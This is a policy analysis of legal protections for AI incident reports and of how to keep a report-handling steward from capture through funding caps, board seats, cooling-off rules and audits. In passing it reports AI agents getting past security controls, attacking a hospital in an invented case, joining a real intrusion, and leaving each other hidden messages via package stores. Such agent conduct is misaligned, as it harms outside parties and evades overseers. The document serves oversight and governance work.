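| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (2015) | Technical signs of cyber threats, and defences against them | The press, lawsuits over the act of sharing, and much use by regulators | Certain crimes, including computer fraud; threats to life | In force only until 11 December |

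The Patient Safety Act gives reports the strongest protection. If Larkfield were a hospital and the report concerned a drug error, patients could not obtain it by subpoena or use it as evidence. A prosecutor could use it only after a judge had read it privately and found that it contained material evidence of a crime and that the evidence was not reasonably available elsewhere. The Act bars civil, criminal and administrative subpoenas but doesn't mention congressional ones.

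The Act also limits who can hold the reports. A health insurer cannot run a listed safety organisation, and regulators and accreditors may take part only through a separate unit with extra safeguards. Congress and the health department thus saw the same conflicts of interest that weaken insurers and self-regulators as stewards of AI reports.

Hospitals have used the protection. In 2019 the health department's inspector general found that 59% of general acute-care hospitals worked with a safety organisation, and nearly all of those found it valuable. Some hospitals were unsure how well the law protected them. The figures do not measure how many errors hospitals left out of their reports.

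The 2002 law is stricter with officials who leak. They can go to prison for up to a year. But it bars only "direct" use of the information in civil lawsuits, so a lawyer who learned of the engineer's warning could still ask Larkfield for a copy of her email.

The 2015 law gives broader protections to a narrower kind of information. Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that companies may share with one another as well as with the government. According to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), the law exempts this sharing from competition law and open-records laws, and lets companies keep legal privilege over what they share. It also overrides conflicting state laws. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) calls this override critical to companies' confidence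 that they could share without costly litigation. The law protects a company from lawsuits for sharing a warning, but not from liability for whatever the warning describes.

### Do they cover a control incident?

None of the three laws covers control incidents as a category. The National Law Review explains that in a cybersecurity incident a computer system or its information is the target, while in a control incident the AI system is the source. An agent can cause a control incident without hacking anything, for example by making an unauthorised payment or moving a machine without permission.

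The Patient Safety Act would not help Larkfield, because it does not provide health care. The hospital could use the Act if the agent had affected a patient's treatment and the hospital analysed what happened.

Larkfield could argue that the 2002 law covers its report because the agent tried to attack a hospital, and health care counts as critical infrastructure. That argument would be much weaker if the agent had tried to log in to a small clothing shop. Larkfield would also have to send the report to the Department of Homeland Security, but the channel that opened in October invites AI-specific reports to CAISSI and the NSA, which belong to other departments.

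The 2015 law would probably cover part of the report. The method the agent used to get past a security control looks like the technical information the law describes, but the manager's decision to let the tests continue does not. Larkfield could share only the protected part, though other developers then couldn't learn from how staff responded to a warning.

That law has also been unreliable. It expired on 30 September 2025, leaving companies without legal protection for sharing for six weeks, according to CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026). It lapsed again at the end of January 2026. Congress renewed it on 3 February, retroactively to the original expiry date, but a company deciding what to share in October 2025 could not have relied on that. Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* warned during the first lapse that the uncertainty might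 discourage sharing.

In September Congress extended the law again, but only into December. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the relevant committee, had blocked a longer renewal because he wanted to address free speech concerns. A Treasury clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which brings companies and agencies together to find and fix software flaws, also depends on the law's protections.

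Industry groups wanted Congress to renew the cyber threat-sharing law through the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The House version would extend the law through 2035. It would also define AI and address AI that companies use for cybersecurity, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. That would help network defenders, which is different from protecting a developer whose own agent attacks a network. The bill had stalled in the Senate, and its future was uncertain after the elections.

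If the 2015 law expires, whatever companies shared while it was in force stays protected. An AI law should include the same protection, so that a report filed in March 2027 is still protected if Congress lets the scheme end in 2030.

### When rivals exchange reports

Competitors can learn from each other's accidents without breaking competition law. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Technical warnings are unlike prices and production plans, which competitors could use to compete less.

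The password trick in Larkfield's report is a safety lesson, but a competitor could use the July release date to plan its own launch. The steward should remove such dates, along with prices, customers' names and plans for buying computing power. Each developer should then decide for itself how to respond to the warning. If several agreed to postpone their releases because of it, they would run a much greater legal risk than if they had only received it.

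American companies that shared prices and costs through a third party once followed a rule of thumb from federal antitrust guidance for health care. The exchange needed at least five contributors, none supplying more than a quarter of any figure, and the data had to be more than three months old. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew the guidance in 2023, concerned that it was out of date and too permissive. It was not written for accident reports, but it shows why a group of four or five developers needs more care than an association with hundreds of members.

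The 2015 law's exemption from competition law would cover exchanges about cyber threats. A new AI law could extend the exemption to exchanges about the causes of control incidents and near misses, while leaving agreements on prices and release dates open to challenge.

### Britain's safe space for health investigations

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body has examined serious safety problems in English health care in its present form since October 2023. Parliament gave it a "safe space" rule, which forbids it to disclose what staff and patients tell investigators or other unpublished material it collects. Breaking this rule can be a crime. The body still publishes its findings in reports, which courts generally cannot use to decide who is liable.

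The protection has exceptions. The body may pass on information needed to deal with a serious and continuing safety risk. Anyone else can apply to the High Court for disclosure, and the court must weigh the interests of justice against the damage to future investigations. In Larkfield's case, a judge would have to consider whether other developers would stop talking to the steward if the patients got the report. An American judge handling an ordinary subpoena has no statutory duty to weigh that damage.

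The British body chooses what to investigate and can compel people to answer, so it resembles an accident investigator more than a steward. It may also move closer to enforcement, because in July 2025 the government accepted a recommendation to transfer the body's work to the Care Quality Commission, which regulates hospitals and can prosecute them. The plan was to keep it as a distinct unit with the same role, but hospital staff might reasonably wonder how separate that unit would be.

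### The argument over safe harbours

A safe harbour is a legal promise either not to use a qualifying report against the company that filed it or to treat that company more leniently. GovAI recommended in September that policymakers pilot safe harbours to encourage candid, early reporting. It paired this with stricter duties for developers, who would have to report near misses, preserve specified data, plan how to fix failures and undergo checks that they had carried out the plans.

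*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) had already proposed, before the events of 2026, protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. For a voluntary scheme, it suggested that developers pay a deposit before joining and gradually get it back if they participate in good faith. The deposit would have to be very large to influence the biggest developers.

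Safe harbours differ in scope. A narrow one would stop the patients from using Larkfield's report but leave them free to sue over the break-in. A broader one could excuse the company for the event itself, as aviation's penalty waiver does for some pilots. An Illinois bill that OpenAI backed in 2026 is closer to the broad kind. It would limit lawsuits over catastrophic harm if the developer had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly (Tomolia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). Under such a law, victims could lose even if they could prove that the developer was careless.

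Critics worry that companies would use safe harbours to hide wrongdoing. Larkfield could send the steward every embarrassing document and then tell the patients' lawyers that the law protected all of those documents. In its comments on a proposed framework for testing models, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argued that the framework needed liability for severe harms as a backstop, "with no blanket safe harbor".

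Critics have some reason for concern, because several hospitals tried to use the Patient Safety Act to withhold incident reports that state law required them to keep. In 2016 the federal health department said in guidance that the Act does not protect records a hospital makes to meet other legal duties. The next year Florida's Supreme Court ordered a hospital to give such reports to the family of an injured patient.

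A carefully drafted AI law could prevent the most obvious abuses:

- It would protect only what the company wrote for the steward. The patients could still get the logs and the engineer's email. Congress used a similar rule in a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks.
- Larkfield would have to report within a fixed period of discovering the event, perhaps 30 days, so it could not wait until someone threatened to sue.
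- The protection would not apply if a person at the company had deliberately caused the event or lied in the report. An agent's uninstructed action would not count as deliberate.
- The safe harbour would apply to near misses. If an agent had harmed an outsider, the company would have to tell that person, and the ordinary law would apply.

Even with these limits, protecting the report would put the patients at some disadvantage. A three-page explanation can be more useful in court than a million pages of logs, and the patients' lawyers might never find the engineer's email. Supporters can reply that Larkfield would probably not have written the explanation without protection, so the patients lose nothing they would otherwise have had. This is less convincing if Larkfield needed to write something similar for its own engineers. Its internal analysis should therefore stay open to the patients'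 lawyers, even though Larkfield might then write it more cautiously.

A pilot could test both sides' predictions. If participating developers report many near misses that nobody else knew about, the safe harbour is probably working. If later lawsuits reveal that they withheld serious near misses from the steward or relabelled old documents as reports, Congress should narrow the safe harbour or let it end for new reports.

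The Trump administration's task force discussed quicker, informal relief at its November meeting, but accounts differ on who would benefit. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* reports that the task force encouraged regulators not to punish companies whose defences AI attacks had overwhelmed. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Egyptian article relaying Bloomberg's reporting, says that officials wanted AI companies to report serious incidents and asked agencies to limit liability for 12 months, with a possible extension.

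On Geller's account, the hospital would get the relief but Larkfield might not, though Larkfield might also qualify on Bloomberg's account. Either way, a request to federal agencies would not bind the patients or a state attorney general, and many lawsuits last longer than 12 months.

### Who could get Larkfield's report?

The table applies the law of early December 2026 to the invented report, except in the last row, which assumes a new AI law modelled on the Patient Safety Act. "Protected" means the seeker has no ordinary legal route to the report. "Partly protected" means a route exists, but an exemption, a judge or a contract may block it. "Exposed" means the seeker could probably get the report. The ratings cover only legal access to the steward's copy and don't account for leaks.

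| Steward | Journalist | Plaintiff | Prosecutor | Regulator | Legislative committee | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Partly protected | Partly protected | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Partly protected |
| UK AISI | Partly protected | Partly protected | Partly protected | Partly protected | Partly protected | Partly protected |
| Frontier Model Forum | Protected | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed, because members share with one another |
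| Federally funded centre | Partly protected | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Partly protected |
| Industry self-regulator | Protected | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Partly protected |
| Insurer | Protected | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Partly protected |
| University | Protected if private; partly protected if public | Partly protected | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Partly protected |
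| Research charity | Protected | Partly protected | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Partly protected |
| Independent steward under a new law | Protected | Protected | Partly protected | Protected | Exposed, unless Congress agrees to limit itself | Protected |

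## How can funding, boards and divided duties limit capture?

A law could stop courts and regulators from obtaining incident reports, but the developers that fund a steward, or the officials who oversee it, could still influence what it publishes. The steward's founders can limit this influence without waiting for Congress by writing rules on funding, board seats and the division of duties into its charter before the first report arrives.

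### Four routes to capture

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that regulation is usually acquired by the industry it covers and then operates mainly for that industry's benefit. One of his examples was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-distance freight to them. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but just 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Nationally, limits tended to be stricter where the average rail journey was short.

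People now call this "regulatory capture", although Stigler's article never used the phrase (Carrigan and Coglianese, *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*). *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) counts regulation as captured only if it repeatedly turns away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and the industry intended this and worked for it. A rule that happens to suit an industry therefore does not by itself show capture.

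Carpenter and Moss also describe "corrosive capture", in which companies weaken the rules or their enforcement. A steward makes no rules, but developers could similarly weaken its work by getting it to send fewer alerts or write milder summaries. The largest developers could also attempt the kind of capture Stigler described, by pressing a steward to recommend safeguards that they already have and smaller rivals cannot afford.

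This research concerns regulators, so it applies to a steward only by analogy. Four of the routes it describes would matter most.

| Route | What outsiders can see | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Each payer's share, if the steward publishes it | A private threat to stop paying |
| Jobs | Staff moving between the steward and developers | A hint that a job may be available later |
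| Information | The terms on which companies supply records | What the companies left out |
| Shared outlook | Very little | Which explanations the staff have stopped questioning |

Stewards would find it hard to avoid relying on companies for information. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) says that policymakers who know little about a technology seek advice from the dominant companies, which have their own interests. A steward that depends on voluntary reports would be in a weaker position than a regulator because it could not order a company to hand over the rest of the evidence.

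Analysts can come to share developers' outlook without any bribe or threat. After years of talking to developers' engineers, they may see an agent's escape as an ordinary software bug. Sometimes they will be right, which makes the change hard to detect. In an 1892 letter, the railway lawyer Richard Olney predicted that the older the federal railway commission got, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss observe that the letter, which scholars have often quoted as evidence of capture, shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected to happen.

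### What it costs to lose a payer

Suppose a steward costs $10 million a year to run and has $5 million in reserve. In one arrangement, six developers each pay $1.67 million. In another, two of them pay $4 million each, together 80% of the budget, and the other four pay $0.5 million each.

| Who stops paying | Yearly loss | How long the reserve lasts | Endowment that would replace the income |
|---|---|---|---|
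| One of six equal payers | $1.67 million | 3 years | $42 million |
| One small payer | $0.5 million | 10 years | $12.5 million |
| One large payer | $4 million | 15 months | $100 million |
| Both large payers | $8 million | 7.5 months | $200 million |
| Everyone | $10 million | 6 months | $250 million |

The table assumes that the steward keeps spending at the same rate and earns nothing on its reserve, and that an endowment earns 4% a year after inflation. Replacing the whole budget would take an endowment of $333 million if it earned 3% instead, or $200 million if it earned 5%.

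If finding a new payer takes 18 months, the steward needs $2.5 million in savings to survive the loss of one equal payer and $6 million to survive the loss of a large one. With only $5 million saved, it would run out of money three months before it could replace the large payer. The director would know this when a large payer complained about a draft, and could feel pressure to change it.

A charter could prevent this by limiting each payer to 20% of the budget. If one payer left, the steward would then lose at most $2 million a year, and the reserve would cover that loss for two and a half years. A contract requiring a year's notice would give the steward another 12 months.

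Equal shares offer less protection if the companies act together. If three of the six withdrew because of the same critical summary, the steward would lose $5 million a year and its reserve would last one year. Stigler expected compact groups of producers to organise more successfully than scattered consumers (ProMarket, 2021), and six developers are a very compact group.

A developer that stopped funding the steward would probably also stop reporting incidents to it. A reserve or an endowment would keep the analysts employed, but they would have fewer reports to analyze.

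### Who should pay

A steward that relies on annual government funding has only one funder, as CAISSI does. US agencies also usually cannot carry unspent money into the next year, so a steward inside an agency would struggle to build up the reserve in the example.

Member dues are quicker to arrange because they need no law. The International Accord, an agreement on safety in clothing factories, charges brands on a sliding scale. AI companies could do the same so that smaller developers could afford to join. But if several bodies compete for fees, companies can look for the most lenient one. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that did not get the top rating for its securities from one agency could go to another. Two competing stewards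 could likewise be tempted to write gentle summaries to win fees.

Kalkar and colleagues prefer to fund outside evaluators of AI systems through a compulsory levy. Their main model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of American public companies. Those companies and stockbrokers must fund it by law, and a company that does not pay faces legal action. Under a similar levy, a developer could complain about a critical alert but would still owe the money, so it would matter much less if two developers supplied 80% of the budget.

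A steward should base the levy on a company's revenue or computing power. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that an evaluator's fees take account of the expected workload, which makes sense if a company needs its models tested. But a steward's workload grows with the number of reports, so the same approach would charge companies more for reporting more incidents.

A levy also leaves the steward exposed to pressure from whoever approves its budget. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves the PCAOB's budget, and in 2021 it also dismissed the board's chair. Congress would have to create the levy, so the steward would need another source of money for its first few years.

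Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts that Meta has removed or left up, shows how a company can pay in advance. Meta funds the board through a trust that initially received $130 million over six years. Meta cannot take that money back, but the board still depends on Meta for further payments. An AI steward could use a trust that spends all its money over ten years. At the same 4% return, this would take about $81 million, roughly a third of the cost of a permanent endowment, but the steward's director would still have to ask for more money near the end of the ten years.

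Philanthropy could provide the whole endowment. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* that Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to a new public benefit fund. Those shares would be worth $100 billion if the company were worth $2 trillion, and the $250 million endowment would take 0.25% of that. To limit the conflict of interest that any charity faces with its donors, the steward's trustees should sell the shares before the first report comes in.

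Government and industry can also share the cost. The US Environmental Protection Agency and motor manufacturers jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution. The two sides may want different findings, so pressure from one may offset pressure from the other. But if each paid half of a steward's $10 million budget, either could still remove $5 million by withdrawing.

Developers could initially pay several years of funding into a trust, with a limit on each developer's share. A levy could replace these contributions if Congress authorized it. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a separately governed administrator, with no company or evaluator on its board, collect the money and pay the evaluators. They also want a protected reserve for work such as incident response, which funders could not veto. A steward could use such a reserve to pay for urgent alerts even during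 a dispute with a funder.

### Seats, terms and dismissal

The board should set policy and choose the director without seeing individual reports. A nine-member board might have two seats for developers, one for government, three for researchers and three for the public. Ordinary decisions would need five votes, so the three developer and government members could not pass one alone.

The developers could still win a vote if the three researchers sided with them, so researchers on the board should hold no shares in AI companies and take no grants from developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends a public register of conflicts of interest, which would let outsiders check for such ties.

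*AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) argues that AI governance must at least be representative, transparent and accountable. Public seats on the board would make it more representative only if the companies did not choose who filled them. One could go to someone from an organisation that an AI agent has harmed, such as Hugging Face. According to Moss and Carpenter's *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, studies suggest that consumer representatives at regulators do better when they agree on their aims and have both expertise and legitimacy. The public members would need a salary and their own technical adviser so that they did not have to rely on the developers' representatives to explain the subject.

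Board members could serve one six-year term, with three seats changing every two years. Members would then not have to please the people who decide on reappointments, and no single election or company merger could replace the whole board.

The director also needs a fixed term. In April 2026 CAISI's director lost the job within days of getting it, and the next one resigned after a few months, the Associated Press reported. The head of NIST has filled in since then. A fixed term may offer little protection inside the federal government, since President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025 before their terms ended. A fixed term would be easier to enforce in a private body.

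The steward's charter could require seven of the nine votes, and a published reason, to dismiss the director early. The developers, researchers and government have only six votes together, so at least one public member would have to agree. However, any three members could protect a bad director until the term ended. Meta's Oversight Board instead requires separate trustees to consent before anyone ends a board member's contract.

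### When staff change sides

Staff who leave a regulator for a company it oversees can take confidential information with them. In 2015 an official at the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, joined the accounting firm KPMG and took details of which KPMG audits the board planned to inspect. Another PCAOB employee, who hoped for a job at KPMG, later leaked more. KPMG used the information to improve those audits before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 it paid $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating in staff exams.

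A steward's analysts would know about unreleased models, and a rival developer might value that knowledge more than a list of audits. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests cooling-off periods for outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. A steward could likewise bar analysts from joining a developer for six months or a year after they last read a report. New staff who came from a developer would also have to wait before reading reports from that developer or its competitors.

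These rules would be difficult to apply in California, where several leading developers are based, because state law generally voids contracts that stop people from taking another job. A steward there might have to keep departing analysts on paid leave instead. If four analysts who each earn $300,000 a year left in the same year and took six months' leave, this would cost $600,000, or 6% of the hypothetical budget. That seems a reasonable price for preventing a competitor from hiring analysts who have just read about a rival's next model.

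### Checking for lessons that disappeared

Financial accounts cannot show that a steward received a warning and did nothing with it. An outside auditor would have to read some of the original reports and check whether a useful lesson reached other developers, how long it took, and who changed the wording.

Kalkar and colleagues propose reviewing evaluators' work by combining a random sample with high-risk cases and cases that have prompted credible complaints. Suppose a steward receives 300 reports a year and suppresses the lessons of 15 of them. A random sample of 50 has about a 94% chance of including at least one of the 15. If the steward suppresses only the two most embarrassing lessons, the chance falls to about 31%. As well as a random sample, the auditor should therefore read every severe case and any case in which the reporter objects to what the steward did.

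The auditor would become another outsider who knew the companies' secrets, so it should read the files on the steward's premises and take no copies. It could report publicly how many files it read and how many had lessons that disappeared without a good reason. Charnock and colleagues would likewise let developers redact sensitive information from embedded evaluators' reports, but leave editorial control with the evaluators.

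Auditors are less likely to notice a shared outlook, because they may have it too. Moss and Carpenter list "devil's advocates" inside agencies as a possible remedy. A steward could assign one analyst to argue for sending each alert that colleagues had decided not to send, and the auditor could read those arguments too.

### Splitting the work between four bodies

Separate bodies could fund the steward, keep the original reports, analyse them and publish the lessons. Aviation already divides some of these jobs. The FAA pays, NASA runs the system and a contractor reads the reports. Moss and Carpenter describe a disagreement about whether dividing power prevents capture. The game theorists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort argued that separate regulators each hold less information, which makes it more costly for an industry to collude with them. The political scientist Nolan McCarty's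 work suggests that in complicated industries, splitting the work can leave each agency with less expertise and make it rely more on insiders.

Both arguments apply to AI, and each split has different costs.

| Split | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Payer from keeper | The payer cannot read a file or punish the company that sent it | The payer has to judge value for money from audits and totals |
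| Keeper from analyst | An analyst who leaves or receives a subpoena has fewer names to reveal | Questions take longer, and the analyst loses context |
| Analyst from publisher | Staff who need a company's cooperation do not have the last word on a critical summary | Someone who knows less about the incident edits the lesson |

Separating the payer has very little downside and should be the first split. Separating the keeper from the analyst is harder to justify because it slows down the analyst's questions. If a question takes one working day to reach the company through the keeper and the answer takes another to come back, three rounds take six working days. If analysts had begun questioning OpenAI about the Hugging Face intrusion this way on 16 July, they would have finished on 24 July, four days after OpenAI itself connected its agents to the attack.

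The analyst would also need to know when two reports came from the same company, because a repeated failure suggests that the first repair did not work. The keeper could give each company a code number, but after a few reports the analyst would soon work out which of the eight leading developers the number stood for. A small, locked office inside the steward could hold the names, let analysts speak to the reporter directly, and log every time someone opened a file.

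Whether splitting analysis and publication between two bodies limits capture depends on who can stop an alert. Suppose a developer wants to bury a lesson, and the analyst and the publisher would each give way to pressure one time in five, independently. A single body doing both jobs would bury the lesson 20% of the time. If both bodies must approve the alert, the developer needs to persuade only one and succeeds 36% of the time. If either can send the alert alone, the developer must persuade both and succeeds 4% of the time.

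Either body should therefore be able to release a lesson on its own once the names have been removed, but both should have to approve any detail that might identify the company. They would also need different sources of money. Otherwise, pressure that worked on one would probably work on the other.

### Warning signs

A fall in reports while known incidents rise should prompt questions. Suppose a steward receives 120 reports in one year and 80 in the next, while the number of public incidents grows from 40 to 60. The ratio of reports to public incidents has fallen from 3 to about 1.3. Companies may have lost confidence in the steward, but better safeguards may also have reduced near misses, or journalists may have become better at finding incidents.

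A more useful figure is how many of the year's public incidents the steward had already heard about. If it already had reports on 14 of 20 incidents one year and 5 of 20 the next, companies were probably withholding more reports. The steward could publish this figure without naming anyone.

A steward can also favor companies in how it writes alerts. If it attributes every incident to an unusual configuration or one person's mistake, readers will not learn that several developers have the same weakness. In 2026, agents at both OpenAI and Trajectory Labs used shared stores of software packages to leave each other messages, so a steward with reports from both should have named the shared defect. An alert might legitimately omit a pattern because the steward is new and has too few reports to show one, or because it left details vague to protect a reporter. The auditor could check the original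 files to see whether either reason applied.

Missing publications are the easiest sign for the public to notice. In August 2026, Congress began asking why CAISSI had stopped publishing reports on AI systems. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings, while others thought that closer ties could bring it more attention and money. The centre had also lost staff, which could partly explain the missing reports. The gap does not establish capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, because nobody has shown that companies intended and caused it.

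A steward can make such a gap less likely by giving its auditor a copy of the yearly totals before they are due. If the steward is 30 days late, the auditor publishes the totals. The charter should require this arrangement, because a director under pressure might not ask for it.

The right response to a captured steward depends on how much good it still does. Carpenter and Moss call capture "weak" if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and "strong" if the public would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement. A steward that softened its yearly summary but still sent prompt warnings would be worth repairing. If a steward sent almost no warnings while developers used its existence to argue against new laws, the board should close it and return or destroy the files.
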